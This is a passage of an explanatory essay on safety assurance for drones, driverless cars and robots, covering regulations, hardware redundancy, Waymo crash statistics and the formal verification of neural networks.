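*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × min *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

Dynamic programming calculates the cost of action *a* in situation *s* by adding its immediate cost to the average cost of the situations *s′* that may follow, assuming the best action *a′* in each.

Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1 and an instruction to climb carries a penalty of 0.01. With 30 seconds left, the chance of a collision might be 0.005 without a climb and 0.001 with one. The expected penalty is then 0.005 for waiting and 0.011 for climbing, so the system gives no instruction. With 15 seconds left, the chances might be 0.05 and 0.002. The expected penalty is now 0.05 for waiting and 0.012 for climbing, so the system orders a climb. In flight, the computer only has to estimate the current situation and look up the action with the lowest expected penalty. Because the table is fixed,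 engineers can test it in millions of simulated encounters before anyone flies with it. Researchers have also compressed the tables into neural networks, which are harder to verify.

The table's designers assume that the other aircraft will make small random changes to its present course, with probabilities that reflect how aircraft normally fly. A crop duster pulling up sharply at the end of a field fits that model badly. When both aircraft carry compatible systems, the systems coordinate so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends, but many light aircraft have no such equipment.

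The drone also has to detect the other aircraft. This is easiest if the aircraft broadcasts its position through a system such as ADS-B Out. If it broadcasts nothing, the drone needs radar, cameras or ground-based sensors, and it can't use the table until one of these finds the aircraft.

### The rules in late 2026

SORA 2.5 has been an accepted way to comply with Europe's drone regulation since 29 September 2025, according to Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025). Norway accepted applications under the previous version until the end of March 2026, and its authorisations last two years, so some flights approved under that version may continue into 2028. Britain has its own version of SORA, with revised guidance in force from 1 October 2026 (sUAS News, *Navigating UK SORA*, 2026).

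Approval for drone flights in populated places is still slow. CATUAV, a Catalan operator, announced Spain's first SAIL III authorisation in sUAS News' *BCN Drone Center Secures Spain's First SAIL III Authorization* (2026). It allows urban deliveries beyond the pilot's sight, and getting it took nearly a year of work with the manufacturer and the regulator.

In the United States, drone operators still usually need an individual waiver under the Part 107 rules to fly beyond visual line of sight, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations* reports more than 48,000 such flights in the first phase of one federal programme alone.

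The FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, in August 2025. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*, the rule would keep drones at or below 400 feet and require them to take off from approved sites with controlled access. The final version was legally due by 7 December 2026. On 3 December, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the text was still under the regulatory review that began in July.

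Right of way has been one of the difficult points. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would in some circumstances have to give way to drones. Exceptions include aircraft landing at or leaving airports and flights over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comment on this part in January 2026. Ryan notes that the Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the agency's planning for preventing collisions between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

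### Brakes, steering and power in a driverless car

In an ordinary car, the driver is the backup. If the brake booster fails, the driver can still slow the car by pushing hard on the pedal, and if the power steering fails, the driver can still steer by pulling hard on the wheel. A car with nobody in the driver's seat needs a second way to brake and steer. A typical design has two brake controllers that can each stop the car, two steering motors or one motor with two separate sets of windings, and two power supplies. A switch between the supplies isolates a short circuit before it can drain both.

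ISO 26262 sets reliability requirements for this hardware. It grades hazards from A to D by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and whether someone could still control the car. Total loss of braking in a driverless car is grade D. The usual target for that grade is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour.

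Engineers treat the target as a budget. They might allot 4 × 10⁻⁹ to the brake controllers, 3 × 10⁻⁹ to the power supplies, and the rest to wiring and valves. Suppose that each controller fails once in 100,000 hours, so its failure rate *λ* is 10⁻⁵ per hour. One controller alone would exceed its share 2,500 times over. With two, the main danger is that the backup has already failed unnoticed when the first one fails. If the car tests the backup every *T* hours, this happens at a rate of roughly

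*R* = *λ*²*T*/2

If the car tests the backup every hour, *R* is 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour, far below the allotted share. If the workshop tests it only once in 1,000 hours, *R* is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than ten times too high. So the same two controllers can pass or fail depending on how often the backup is tested. The calculation also assumes that nothing disables both controllers at once, as water in a shared housing could.

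Meeting the target does not rule out failures. At a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day would still have about one brake failure every 1,000 days. The target also covers only random hardware failures. ISO 26262 deals with software errors and design mistakes through rules for the development process, because nobody can work out their failure rate from a component's record.

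After a first failure, the remaining hardware only has to work until the car stops. Redundancy can keep the car able to reach the hard shoulder, but the driving software still has to find the shoulder.

### Taking the conditions away

All these solutions rely on an explicit requirement, physics that engineers can measure, a bounded environment and a safe state to fall back to. Each solution becomes much weaker when one of these conditions is missing.

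Engineers can design a drone to follow either right-of-way rule under dispute in the United States, but they cannot finish the design until the regulator chooses one. If drones must give way to every aircraft, each drone needs a sensor, either its own or a shared one on the ground, that can detect aircraft that broadcast nothing. If aircraft that broadcast nothing must give way to drones, a simple radio receiver can detect a much larger share of the aircraft that a drone must avoid, but the pilots of the other aircraft have to spot the drone. If a light aeroplane and a drone approach each other at a closing speed of 80 metres per second and the pilot notices the drone at 400 metres, the pilot has five seconds to avoid it.

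A geofence works only if the drone's position is known, and satellite signals do not reach underground mines. Farrell and colleagues describe a project in which an inspection drone had to retrace its path and land safely after a failure such as a lost signal. The team could not rely on a mapped boundary, so it had to analyse the hazards of flying close to rock and equipment, and test the return flight in a laboratory and a simulated mine.

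Boundaries also fail when people can cross them. In *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025) report on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies. One group discussed a robot that inspects railway lines and was particularly concerned about trespassers, because human operators can often deal with them better than a robot can. Participants also concluded that a safety case should state its assumptions about the environment and cover fallback modes as well as normal operation.

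A drone in flight cannot reach a safe state by stopping, as a car can by parking. A fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay up, a multirotor can hover only until its battery runs out, and cutting the motors brings either one down. EASA counts an unplanned termination of the flight as a loss of control, even inside the approved volume, and applies the same term to any situation whose outcome "highly relies on providence". Before take-off, the operator therefore has to secure an area where the drone can come down safely. Under SORA, this means few people below, a buffer and perhaps a parachute.

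### Robots that fall when the power is cut

An industrial arm is simple to stop because its brakes hold it in place when the power is cut. A humanoid robot falls over when it loses power, so an emergency stop creates a new hazard.

Under the separation formula, a humanoid that can fall must stay much farther from people than the arm. Suppose it is a rigid body 1.7 metres tall, already leaning 5 degrees when its motors go limp. It hits the floor about 1.2 seconds later, with its head landing at around 7 metres per second. With the same reaction time and allowances as the arm, a person walking towards it covers 2.08 metres in the meantime, the robot moves 0.1 metres before it reacts, and its body reaches another 1.7 metres as it falls. Adding 0.3 metres for reach and uncertainty gives a safe distance of about 4.2 metres, compared with 1.19 for the arm, so the humanoid cannot hand anything to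 a person while keeping that distance.

Existing standards do not cover industrial mobile robots that balance actively. According to a proposal for a new standard, published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them. ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, does not apply to industrial workplaces.

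ISO lists the new standard, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft, which national bodies can still comment on. It covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A later part will cover how firms install and use the robots. Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the work, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication in 2028. Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards*, an unofficial guide, estimates 2027.

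Engineers have several partial remedies. A second power supply can keep the balance system running after the arms have stopped, and the robot can crouch or sit down before its motors switch off. A wheeled base with a low centre of gravity avoids most of the problem. But crouching takes time and requires the joints, sensors and software that may have just failed. Nobody has a method that brings a legged robot to rest safely beside a person after every plausible failure.

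### Which class each problem falls into

Engineering can keep industrial arms and wheeled robots a safe distance from trained workers. It can do the same for humanoids if a barrier keeps people far enough away that the robot can't fall on them. Safety remains unsolved for humanoids that work within arm's length of people, because they have no dependable way to stop safely.

Engineering can keep a drone inside an approved volume wherever satellite positioning works, and can keep it away from aircraft that broadcast their position. For small drones, detecting aircraft that broadcast nothing takes substantial resources, because radar is heavy and expensive and most operators cannot afford a network of ground sensors. Certifying a large drone to fly over a city also takes substantial resources.

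Keeping a car's brakes, steering and power available after a hardware failure is an engineering problem. Manufacturers know the failure rates of the parts, can calculate how much redundancy they need, and can spread its cost over every car they build.

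## Showing that accidents are rare enough

Manufacturers know how often a brake controller fails because they have thousands of identical ones in service. A new driving system has no such record, so its accident rate has to be measured by driving it, and the rarer the accidents, the more driving that takes.

### What counts as safe enough

The simplest target is a crash rate no worse than the average driver's, for which public agencies already collect data. However, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), points out that human crash rates include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating them does not make a system "safe". The target also does not specify whether the average covers a country, a city or only the streets a robotaxi uses.

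Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard, that of a "careful and competent" human driver. The government consulted on ten draft principles until 9 September 2026. Ministers will use them to authorise vehicles and to review the whole fleet every year, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*. The trade body techUK notes in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that Parliament must still approve the final text. It supports describing behaviours instead of setting numerical targets, and says the standard matches international regulation. The new UN rules for fully autonomous vehicles do not take effect until January 2027.

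Nobody knows the crash rate of a careful and competent driver. Calculating it requires knowing how many miles sober, attentive people drive, and Waymo says this figure is not readily available.

A third target is a "positive balance of risks", which a German government ethics commission used in 2017 to mean that the technology prevents more harm than it causes. The British Act also requires roads to be safer with the vehicles than without them. But total harm can fall while risk shifts from one group to another. Suppose that 70 people in cars and 30 pedestrians die in a city each year, and that robotaxis change these figures to 40 and 40. Twenty fewer people die overall, but ten more pedestrians die, and they did not choose to ride in a robotaxi. *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* (Menon and Alexander, 2018) includes such risk transfer among the ethical factors in a system's safety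 justification.

The British draft, as reported by The National Law Review, rules out "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users" but does not define "disproportionate". In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne also criticise the requirement to "be considerate around" vulnerable road users as weaker than the careful and competent standard.

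Aviation's limit of one catastrophic equipment failure per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) is far lower than the death rate in ordinary driving. At an average of 30 miles per hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death every 3 million hours, some 300 times the aviation limit. But that limit applies to equipment failures and doesn't specify how to count an accident in which every part works and the software misjudges a pedestrian.

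### How much driving a claim needs

Suppose that accidents happen at a constant rate *r* per mile, independently of one another. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is *e*⁻ʳⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below *r*, a fleet must drive so far without an accident that this would happen only 5 percent of the time at rate *r*:

*e*⁻ʳⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 20 / *r* ≈ 3/*r*

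*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this zero-failure bound to the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

The American road death rate has changed little. The Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* reports that more than 36,000 people die on the roads each year. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, which makes the rate about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles.

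A single death raises the number of miles required. With one death, the fleet must drive 4.7/*r*, or about 435 million miles, and with two it must drive 6.3/*r*, or about 578 million. Measuring the rate takes even more driving than showing that it is below a limit. With *k* deaths, the relative error is about 1.96/√*k*, so estimating the rate to within 20 percent requires 96 deaths. At the human rate, a fleet would drive 8.8 billion miles before recording that many.

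For the aviation target, the bound is 3 billion hours, which would take a thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day more than 800 years. For hardware, engineers avoid such long tests by multiplying the failure rates of independent parts, as they do for a car's two brake controllers. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argued that this does not work for software. Programs written by different teams can contain the same mistake, and showing that they fail independently would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

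Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 using Bayesian statistics, which updates a prior belief as evidence comes in. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. A thousand hours without a failure therefore justify very little confidence that the program will run for the next million without one.

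### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example. They drove those miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

The company uses police records and traffic counts from the areas where it operates to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also corrects for the 32 percent that people do not report to the police. The comparison includes every crash, whoever was at fault.

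On this basis, Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer crashes in which anyone reported an injury, 82 percent fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 95 percent fewer in which someone was seriously injured or killed. The reduction varies a good deal between types of injury crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
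| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

About half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear, and its cars have only a limited ability to keep other drivers from hitting them from behind.

These reductions are too large to be due to chance. Waymo had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, an 82 percent reduction. If the human figure is exact, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction runs from roughly 79 to 85 percent. For serious-injury crashes, the counts are about 3 and 58, and the interval runs from 85 to 99 percent. In Los Angeles, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 67.1 million miles, so by the zero-failure bound its rate there is probably below 0.045 per million miles, less than a third of the human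 rate of 0.15.

Confidence intervals account only for chance, not for errors in the human benchmark. If the benchmark were not corrected for unreported crashes, for example, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82.

The latest peer-reviewed version of the comparison (Kusano et al., 2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*) covered 56.7 million miles. The current figures come from the same methods applied to almost five times that distance.

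Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare deaths, and a rough calculation supports this. In data from Teoh and colleagues, which exclude freeways, human drivers in four of these areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, which is higher than the national death rate partly because a two-car crash counts once for each car. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles.

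Waymo's cars were in two publicly known fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, a collision involving an empty Waymo and at least five other vehicles killed one person. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist in Phoenix ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by a car that fled. If six fatal crashes are expected, two or fewer happen by chance about 6 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. A third fatal crash happened in Dallas in August 2026, outside the five areas. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three, but the human figures also include crashes that were not the driver's fault.

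### Independent readings of the record

Teoh and colleagues made their own comparison, which is still a preprint. They started with 977 crashes that American operators had reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) up to the end of 2024. Operators had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22 percent of the 736 crashes that qualified for the study met this standard, even counting the doubtful cases.

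Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68 percent fewer, a ratio of 0.32 with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40. Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle only twice, 91 percent less often than human drivers. For cyclists the ratio was 1.19, but with only three crashes the interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69, which was too wide to show whether Waymo had shifted risk onto cyclists. Waymo's own later count of 9 injury crashes where 65 were expected suggests that it had not.

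The cities differed widely. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix and 71 percent below it in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent above, on very few miles. For San Francisco, Waymo itself reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes. Most of the disagreement comes from the human benchmark. The table gives injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, first as IIHS counts them, then with the 32 percent correction added, then as Waymo calculates them:

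| City | IIHS | IIHS, corrected | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The two benchmarks are almost identical in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's is more than three times higher in San Francisco. The IIHS figure covers the whole urbanised area, while Waymo's gives extra weight to the dense districts where its cars mostly drive and where people crash more often. That weighting is sensible, but its effect is very large. With the corrected IIHS benchmark, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be about 64 percent, though this is approximate because the years and boundaries differ somewhat. Waymo does better than the average driver on either benchmark, but the 90 percent figure depends on which one is used.

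Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because they have no occupants to hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty. Jang (2026) estimated this effect in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint that covers all American operators. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the more serious driverless crashes, and in 44 percent of those where the robotaxi had people in it, compared with 66 percent for human drivers. Empty cars therefore explain about 42 percent of the gap in severity. They explain much less of Waymo's lower crash rate, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82 percent as injury crashes.

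Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the safety benefit. But with 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, robotaxis would have to drive more than five times the miles they replace before the benefit disappeared.

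Some critics say that comparing Waymo's cars with the average car, which may be old, mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Insurance data partly rebut this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which injury claims were 92 percent lower than for all human-driven cars and 90 percent lower than for the newest ones. The drivers of those newer cars still included tired and distracted people, so the study does not show whether Waymo meets the careful and competent standard.

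Crash counts can mislead in either direction if they don't account for miles driven. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, mainly because it had more cars on the road. Of the 186 reported so far in 2026, just over 80 percent caused no apparent injury, and 82 happened while the Waymo was stopped.

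The newspaper also found that Waymo's reported crashes per million miles had fallen from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six. This drop overstates the improvement, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most trivial contacts in June 2025. If the new rule removed the 78 percent of crashes that IIHS considered too minor to report to the police, the rate would fall from 57 to about 12.5 without any change in the driving.

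### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

No other American operator publishes enough mileage for its crash rate to be compared with Waymo's. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has had 18 crashes in California this year, according to the Los Angeles Times. That would be a better rate than Waymo's current one if Zoox had driven ten million miles, but three times worse if it had driven one million. Tesla launched its Cybercab in Austin in September 2026, and federal regulators began investigating whether the vehicle was properly certified. Elon Musk has said that Tesla's robotaxis stop running at 11 p.m. in Austin because the company is still working on avoiding pets that are hard to see in the dark.

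Jang included operators that publish no mileage by comparing the mix of crash types instead of how often crashes happen. The share of crashes in which one car turns across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share involving a single vehicle was at most 56 percent as large. But a fleet could have a reassuring mix and still crash too often. Jang also used a language model to classify the crash descriptions, and could not fully confirm the turning-crash result without it.

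The American reporting rules do not cover driving in China, so neither Jang's comparison nor the IIHS study includes the fleets that Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run there. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco told the Los Angeles Times that the best systems have fewer collisions than human drivers, but that nobody can say this of the industry as a whole.

### Do software updates void the evidence?

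The 2018 objection by Alexander and colleagues to mileage as proof of safety has four steps, of which the last is implicit:

1. A fleet's mileage is evidence about the whole system, and nobody can divide it up to show which parts of the design it supports.
2. Any change to the system therefore invalidates all the evidence.
3. Developers have to keep changing their software, because they cannot realistically develop and maintain a car otherwise.
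4. No version stays in service long enough to collect the miles it needs.

They added that most miles are "boring". Safety depends on emergencies, which are rare in any sample of ordinary driving.

Whether a version can collect enough miles depends on the type of harm being measured. Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week when the company reported on its first 170 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, a version used for eight weeks would cover 32 million miles. Human drivers would have about 121 injury crashes over that distance, including about 7 that seriously injure or kill someone and about 0.7 that are fatal. At Waymo's average rates, the version would have about 21 injury crashes and probably no serious ones, so eight weeks would be enough to show an improvement on both measures. Showing a reduction in deaths would take far longer. A small operator would have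 trouble showing an improvement even in serious injuries.

Some safety evidence remains valid after a system changes. New wording for passenger announcements, for example, does not affect braking. But developers often cannot tell what else a change affects, especially after they retrain a neural network.

Bayesian statistics offers a compromise, in which old miles count for less after a change. Suppose that the old version drove *n* miles without an accident, the new one has driven *m*, and each old mile counts as a fraction *w* of a new one. With a neutral starting assumption, the 95 percent upper limit on the accident rate becomes

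*r* = 3/(*wn* + *m*)

In Los Angeles, Waymo needs 20 million clean miles to show that serious injuries are rarer than with human drivers, and it has driven 67 million. If each mile driven by the old version counts as 0.3 of a mile driven by the new one, the old record is enough. If it counts as 0.1, the new version must drive another 13 million clean miles. Insurers call this weight "credibility", and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies the idea to fleets that move into new conditions.

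Nobody can calculate *w* from the old miles, so a developer who wants a favourable answer can assume a high value. The same problem arises when a company enters a new country. According to The National Law Review, the British draft principles require comparisons with human drivers to use data from comparable locations and circumstances. That would limit the weight given to Phoenix data in London.

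A second reply is that results have stayed stable while the software changed. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was 82 percent after about 170 million miles, after 220 million and after 271 million. Each total includes the earlier miles, so it could hide a recent decline in safety, but for the figure to stay at 82 percent, the reduction over the last 100 million miles must also have been about 82 percent.

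This is evidence about the developer's process more than about any one version. The zero-failure bound applies to releases as well as miles. If 30 releases in a row were no worse than human drivers, then with 95 percent confidence fewer than one in ten releases from the same process would be worse. That is useful but a weak guarantee for a fleet that installs the next release in thousands of cars. It also no longer applies if the company replaces its sensors or starts driving in snow. A fleet with a good average safety record can still have a specific fault, such as the one that led to Waymo's school-bus recall. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service to fix how its cars handled construction sites, although none had been in a related crash in Phoenix.

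Simulation can test a software release before anyone rides in a car running it, and it can skip uneventful miles. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82 percent of the crashes when it replaced the other driver.

Simulators can also estimate a crash rate. If dangerous cut-ins happen once every 10,000 miles and the simulator produces one every mile, each resulting crash counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. *TeraSim* (2025) ran about 6,000 simulated episodes with Autoware's planning software and estimated one crash every 240 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate.

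In that test, the simulator gave Autoware the exact position of every object, so the test could not reveal errors in the system's own vision. A simulator doesn't have to be very accurate to expose software that crashes every 240 miles. But for software that causes one death in 100 million miles, a small error in how often the simulator produces a rare event could change the conclusion, and the simulator leaves out events its designers never thought of.

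Boring miles do not bias a crash rate, because the rate already includes emergencies in their natural proportion, but they do leave some dangers unseen. Suppose that a situation comes up once in a billion miles and the software always kills someone in it. Waymo would have had a 76 percent chance of never encountering it in 271 million miles. If the same software drove all 3 trillion miles that Americans cover in a year, about 3,000 people would die in such situations. That is still far fewer than human drivers kill, but there could be many other situations like this one.

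The objection therefore doesn't rule out all use of mileage as evidence. Mileage has shown that Waymo's service, across many versions of its software, injured fewer people than average drivers would have. But no one can use it to show, before a new version is released, that this version will kill fewer people. Waymo uses its safety case to approve releases and the crash record to check afterwards whether the approval process worked.

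### Why drones and robots have less data

Robotaxi studies depend on a large fleet of similar vehicles, a legal duty to report crashes, published mileage and a crash record for human drivers to serve as a comparison. Drones and robots usually lack most of these.

An American programme recorded more than 48,000 drone flights beyond the operator's sight. If each flight lasted 15 minutes, they total 12,000 hours. Even with no accidents, that would show only that accidents happen less than once in 4,000 hours. The flights also involved different aircraft, routes and operators, so they cannot be treated as a single safety record. There is no obvious human benchmark either, because a delivery drone replaces a van, and the two endanger different people in different ways.

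The warehouse robots in the earlier example may fail to stop at most once in 36.5 million encounters with people. To show that they meet this limit, the firm needs about 110 million encounters without a collision, according to the zero-failure bound. At 5,000 encounters a day, that would take 60 years. A manufacturer with robots in 200 identical warehouses could reach that number in under four months, but real warehouses differ in layout, lighting and staff.

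Both industries can often base their safety arguments on quiet routes and measured stopping distances instead of such statistics. These arguments are much weaker when a neural network has to recognise a person.

### Which class the problem falls into

For cars, showing that a fleet injures fewer people than average drivers do is an engineering problem if the operator publishes its mileage. A few million miles can be enough if the difference is large. Showing the same for deaths is resource-intensive because it takes many more miles. Waymo is close after 271 million miles, and no smaller operator can afford to drive that far. Showing before release that a new version meets a human-level death rate, let alone 10⁻⁹ per hour, remains unsolved because test tracks and simulators do not reproduce real traffic well enough. It is not yet clear which of these categories the "careful and competent"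 standard belongs in.

Showing that accidents are rare enough is an engineering problem for drones that fly over few people, because the operator can limit the harm without proving a very low failure rate. It is unsolved for large drones over cities, whose software would have to meet aviation's target. For robots, it is an engineering problem where the safety argument rests on simple sensors and measured stopping distances, and it is resource-intensive where safety depends on a learned component.

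## Stating and proving what a learned component must do

Crash statistics are available only after a system has been on the road. A proof could settle some questions before release, and it would cover every permitted input instead of a sample. But a proof requires a precise statement of what the component must do, and nobody has such a statement for a network that detects people.

### Why "detect every pedestrian" is not a condition on pixels

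A programmer can write a geofence requirement in one line because the drone already stores its position and the boundary as numbers. "Detect every pedestrian" is harder to write this way because a camera delivers only a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. To turn the requirement into a condition on those numbers, someone would have to define the set of all grids that show a pedestrian and require the output "pedestrian" for each of them.

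Nobody can define the set of images that contain a person. A rule about colour fails because clothes vary, and a rule about outlines fails for someone in a wheelchair or half hidden by a van. Pixels alone can't always show whether a person is present, since a life-size photograph of a man on the side of a bus can produce the same pixel values as a man standing beside it. Listing the images is also infeasible, because even a colour thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels has 256³⁰⁷² possible versions, a number with about 7,400 digits.

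Engineers can write a measurable substitute, such as a requirement that the system report any person within 50 metres who is at least half visible, within 0.2 seconds, in 999 cases out of 1,000. Developers need requirements like this, but they describe people in a street, while the component receives only pixels. The only way to check such a requirement is to collect images, have people label them and count the misses, so the check has all the limits of statistical testing.

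The pedestrian rule also combines several requirements. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) discusses the instruction to stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian you see. It involves how the system perceives a pedestrian in its sensor signals, decides what to do, and carries out the decision. Engineers describe each part in different terms, so they may verify one part and still be unable to draw any conclusion about the whole.

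Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call the difference between the intended and the specified behaviour a "semantic gap" and give three causes for it. The first two are that the environment and the system itself are both too complex and unpredictable to describe completely. The third is that machines are taking over decisions that used to rest on human intuition or ethical judgement, which nobody knows how to specify. The gap weakens the safety case because evidence that a system meets its specification may be only weak evidence that it is safe.

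One example is an automatic emergency brake. If *S* is the set of situations known to be safe, the brake must satisfy *EB*(*S*) ⊆ *S*, meaning that braking from a situation in *S* always leads to a situation in *S*. The formula is short and exact, but applying it is hard because someone has to specify which arrangements of cars, cyclists and wet road belong to *S*, and the car has to recognise them through a camera with lens flare and a radar that picks up false echoes from manhole covers.

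Traffic rules written for people are not exact enough to serve as a specification. Britain's Highway Code tells drivers who have overtaken to return to the left as soon as they can but not to "cut in". Learners find out what "cut in" means from an instructor, over many examples. The Code also tells drivers not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. Whether a car obeys this rule depends on what the other driver was about to do, so any exact version needs assumptions about other people, and the safety argument fails if those assumptions are wrong.

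The problem also arises for drones and robots. A delivery drone that has learned to land in gusty wind needs a requirement that covers wind unlike any in its training. A robot that helps people dress has to judge when they want help and how to give it, and people differ too much for a fixed rule.

Rueß and Burton distinguish between difficulties that come from the task and those that come from a particular learning technique. The lack of a definition of a pedestrian comes from the task, so a better network would not fix it.

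### A property that engineers can write

Researchers have therefore concentrated on a more modest requirement that needs no definition of a pedestrian. Take one image *x* that the network *f* labels correctly. The network is robust at *x* if small changes never alter the label:

for every *x′* with |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for all *i*, *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*)

Here *xᵢ* is one of the colour values in the image, and *ε* is the most that any of them may change. A common choice is *ε* = 2/255, which lets each value move by up to two of its 255 steps, too little for a person to notice. For a network that outputs a number, such as a steering angle, the output must stay within an acceptable range instead.

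Testing cannot establish this property, because even a tiny *ε* allows too many images to try, but a proof can cover them all at once. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each input with a range and calculates the range of values each layer can output.

A network with two inputs is enough to show how it works. Let *x₁* lie in [0.9, 1.1] and *x₂* in [−0.1, 0.1], and let

*h₁* = ReLU(*x₁* − *x₂*), *h₂* = ReLU(*x₁* + *x₂*), *y* = *h₁* − *h₂*

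ReLU is the most common building block of neural networks. It passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the requirement is *y* ≤ 0.3.

Both *x₁* − *x₂* and *x₁* + *x₂* lie in [0.8, 1.2], so ReLU changes neither of them. The output is therefore (*x₁* − *x₂*) − (*x₁* + *x₂*) = −2*x₂*, whose maximum is 0.2, so the requirement holds. The interval method, however, uses only the separate bounds *h₁* ≤ 1.2 and *h₂* ≥ 0.8, which give *y* ≤ 0.4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because it combines a case where *x₁* is 1.1 with a case where *x₁* is 0.9, and *x₁* cannot have both values at once.

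Branch-and-bound repairs this by cutting the problem into pieces. If the bound on a piece is good enough, the program sets that piece aside. If not, it looks for an input that really does break the requirement, and if it finds none, it cuts the piece again. Halving both inputs gives four boxes:

| *x₁* | *x₂* | *h₁* | *h₂* | Upper bound on *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.9, 1.0] | [−0.1, 0] | [0.9, 1.1] | [0.8, 1.0] | 0.3 |
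| [1.0, 1.1] | [−0.1, 0] | [1.0, 1.2] | [0.9, 1.1] | 0.3 |
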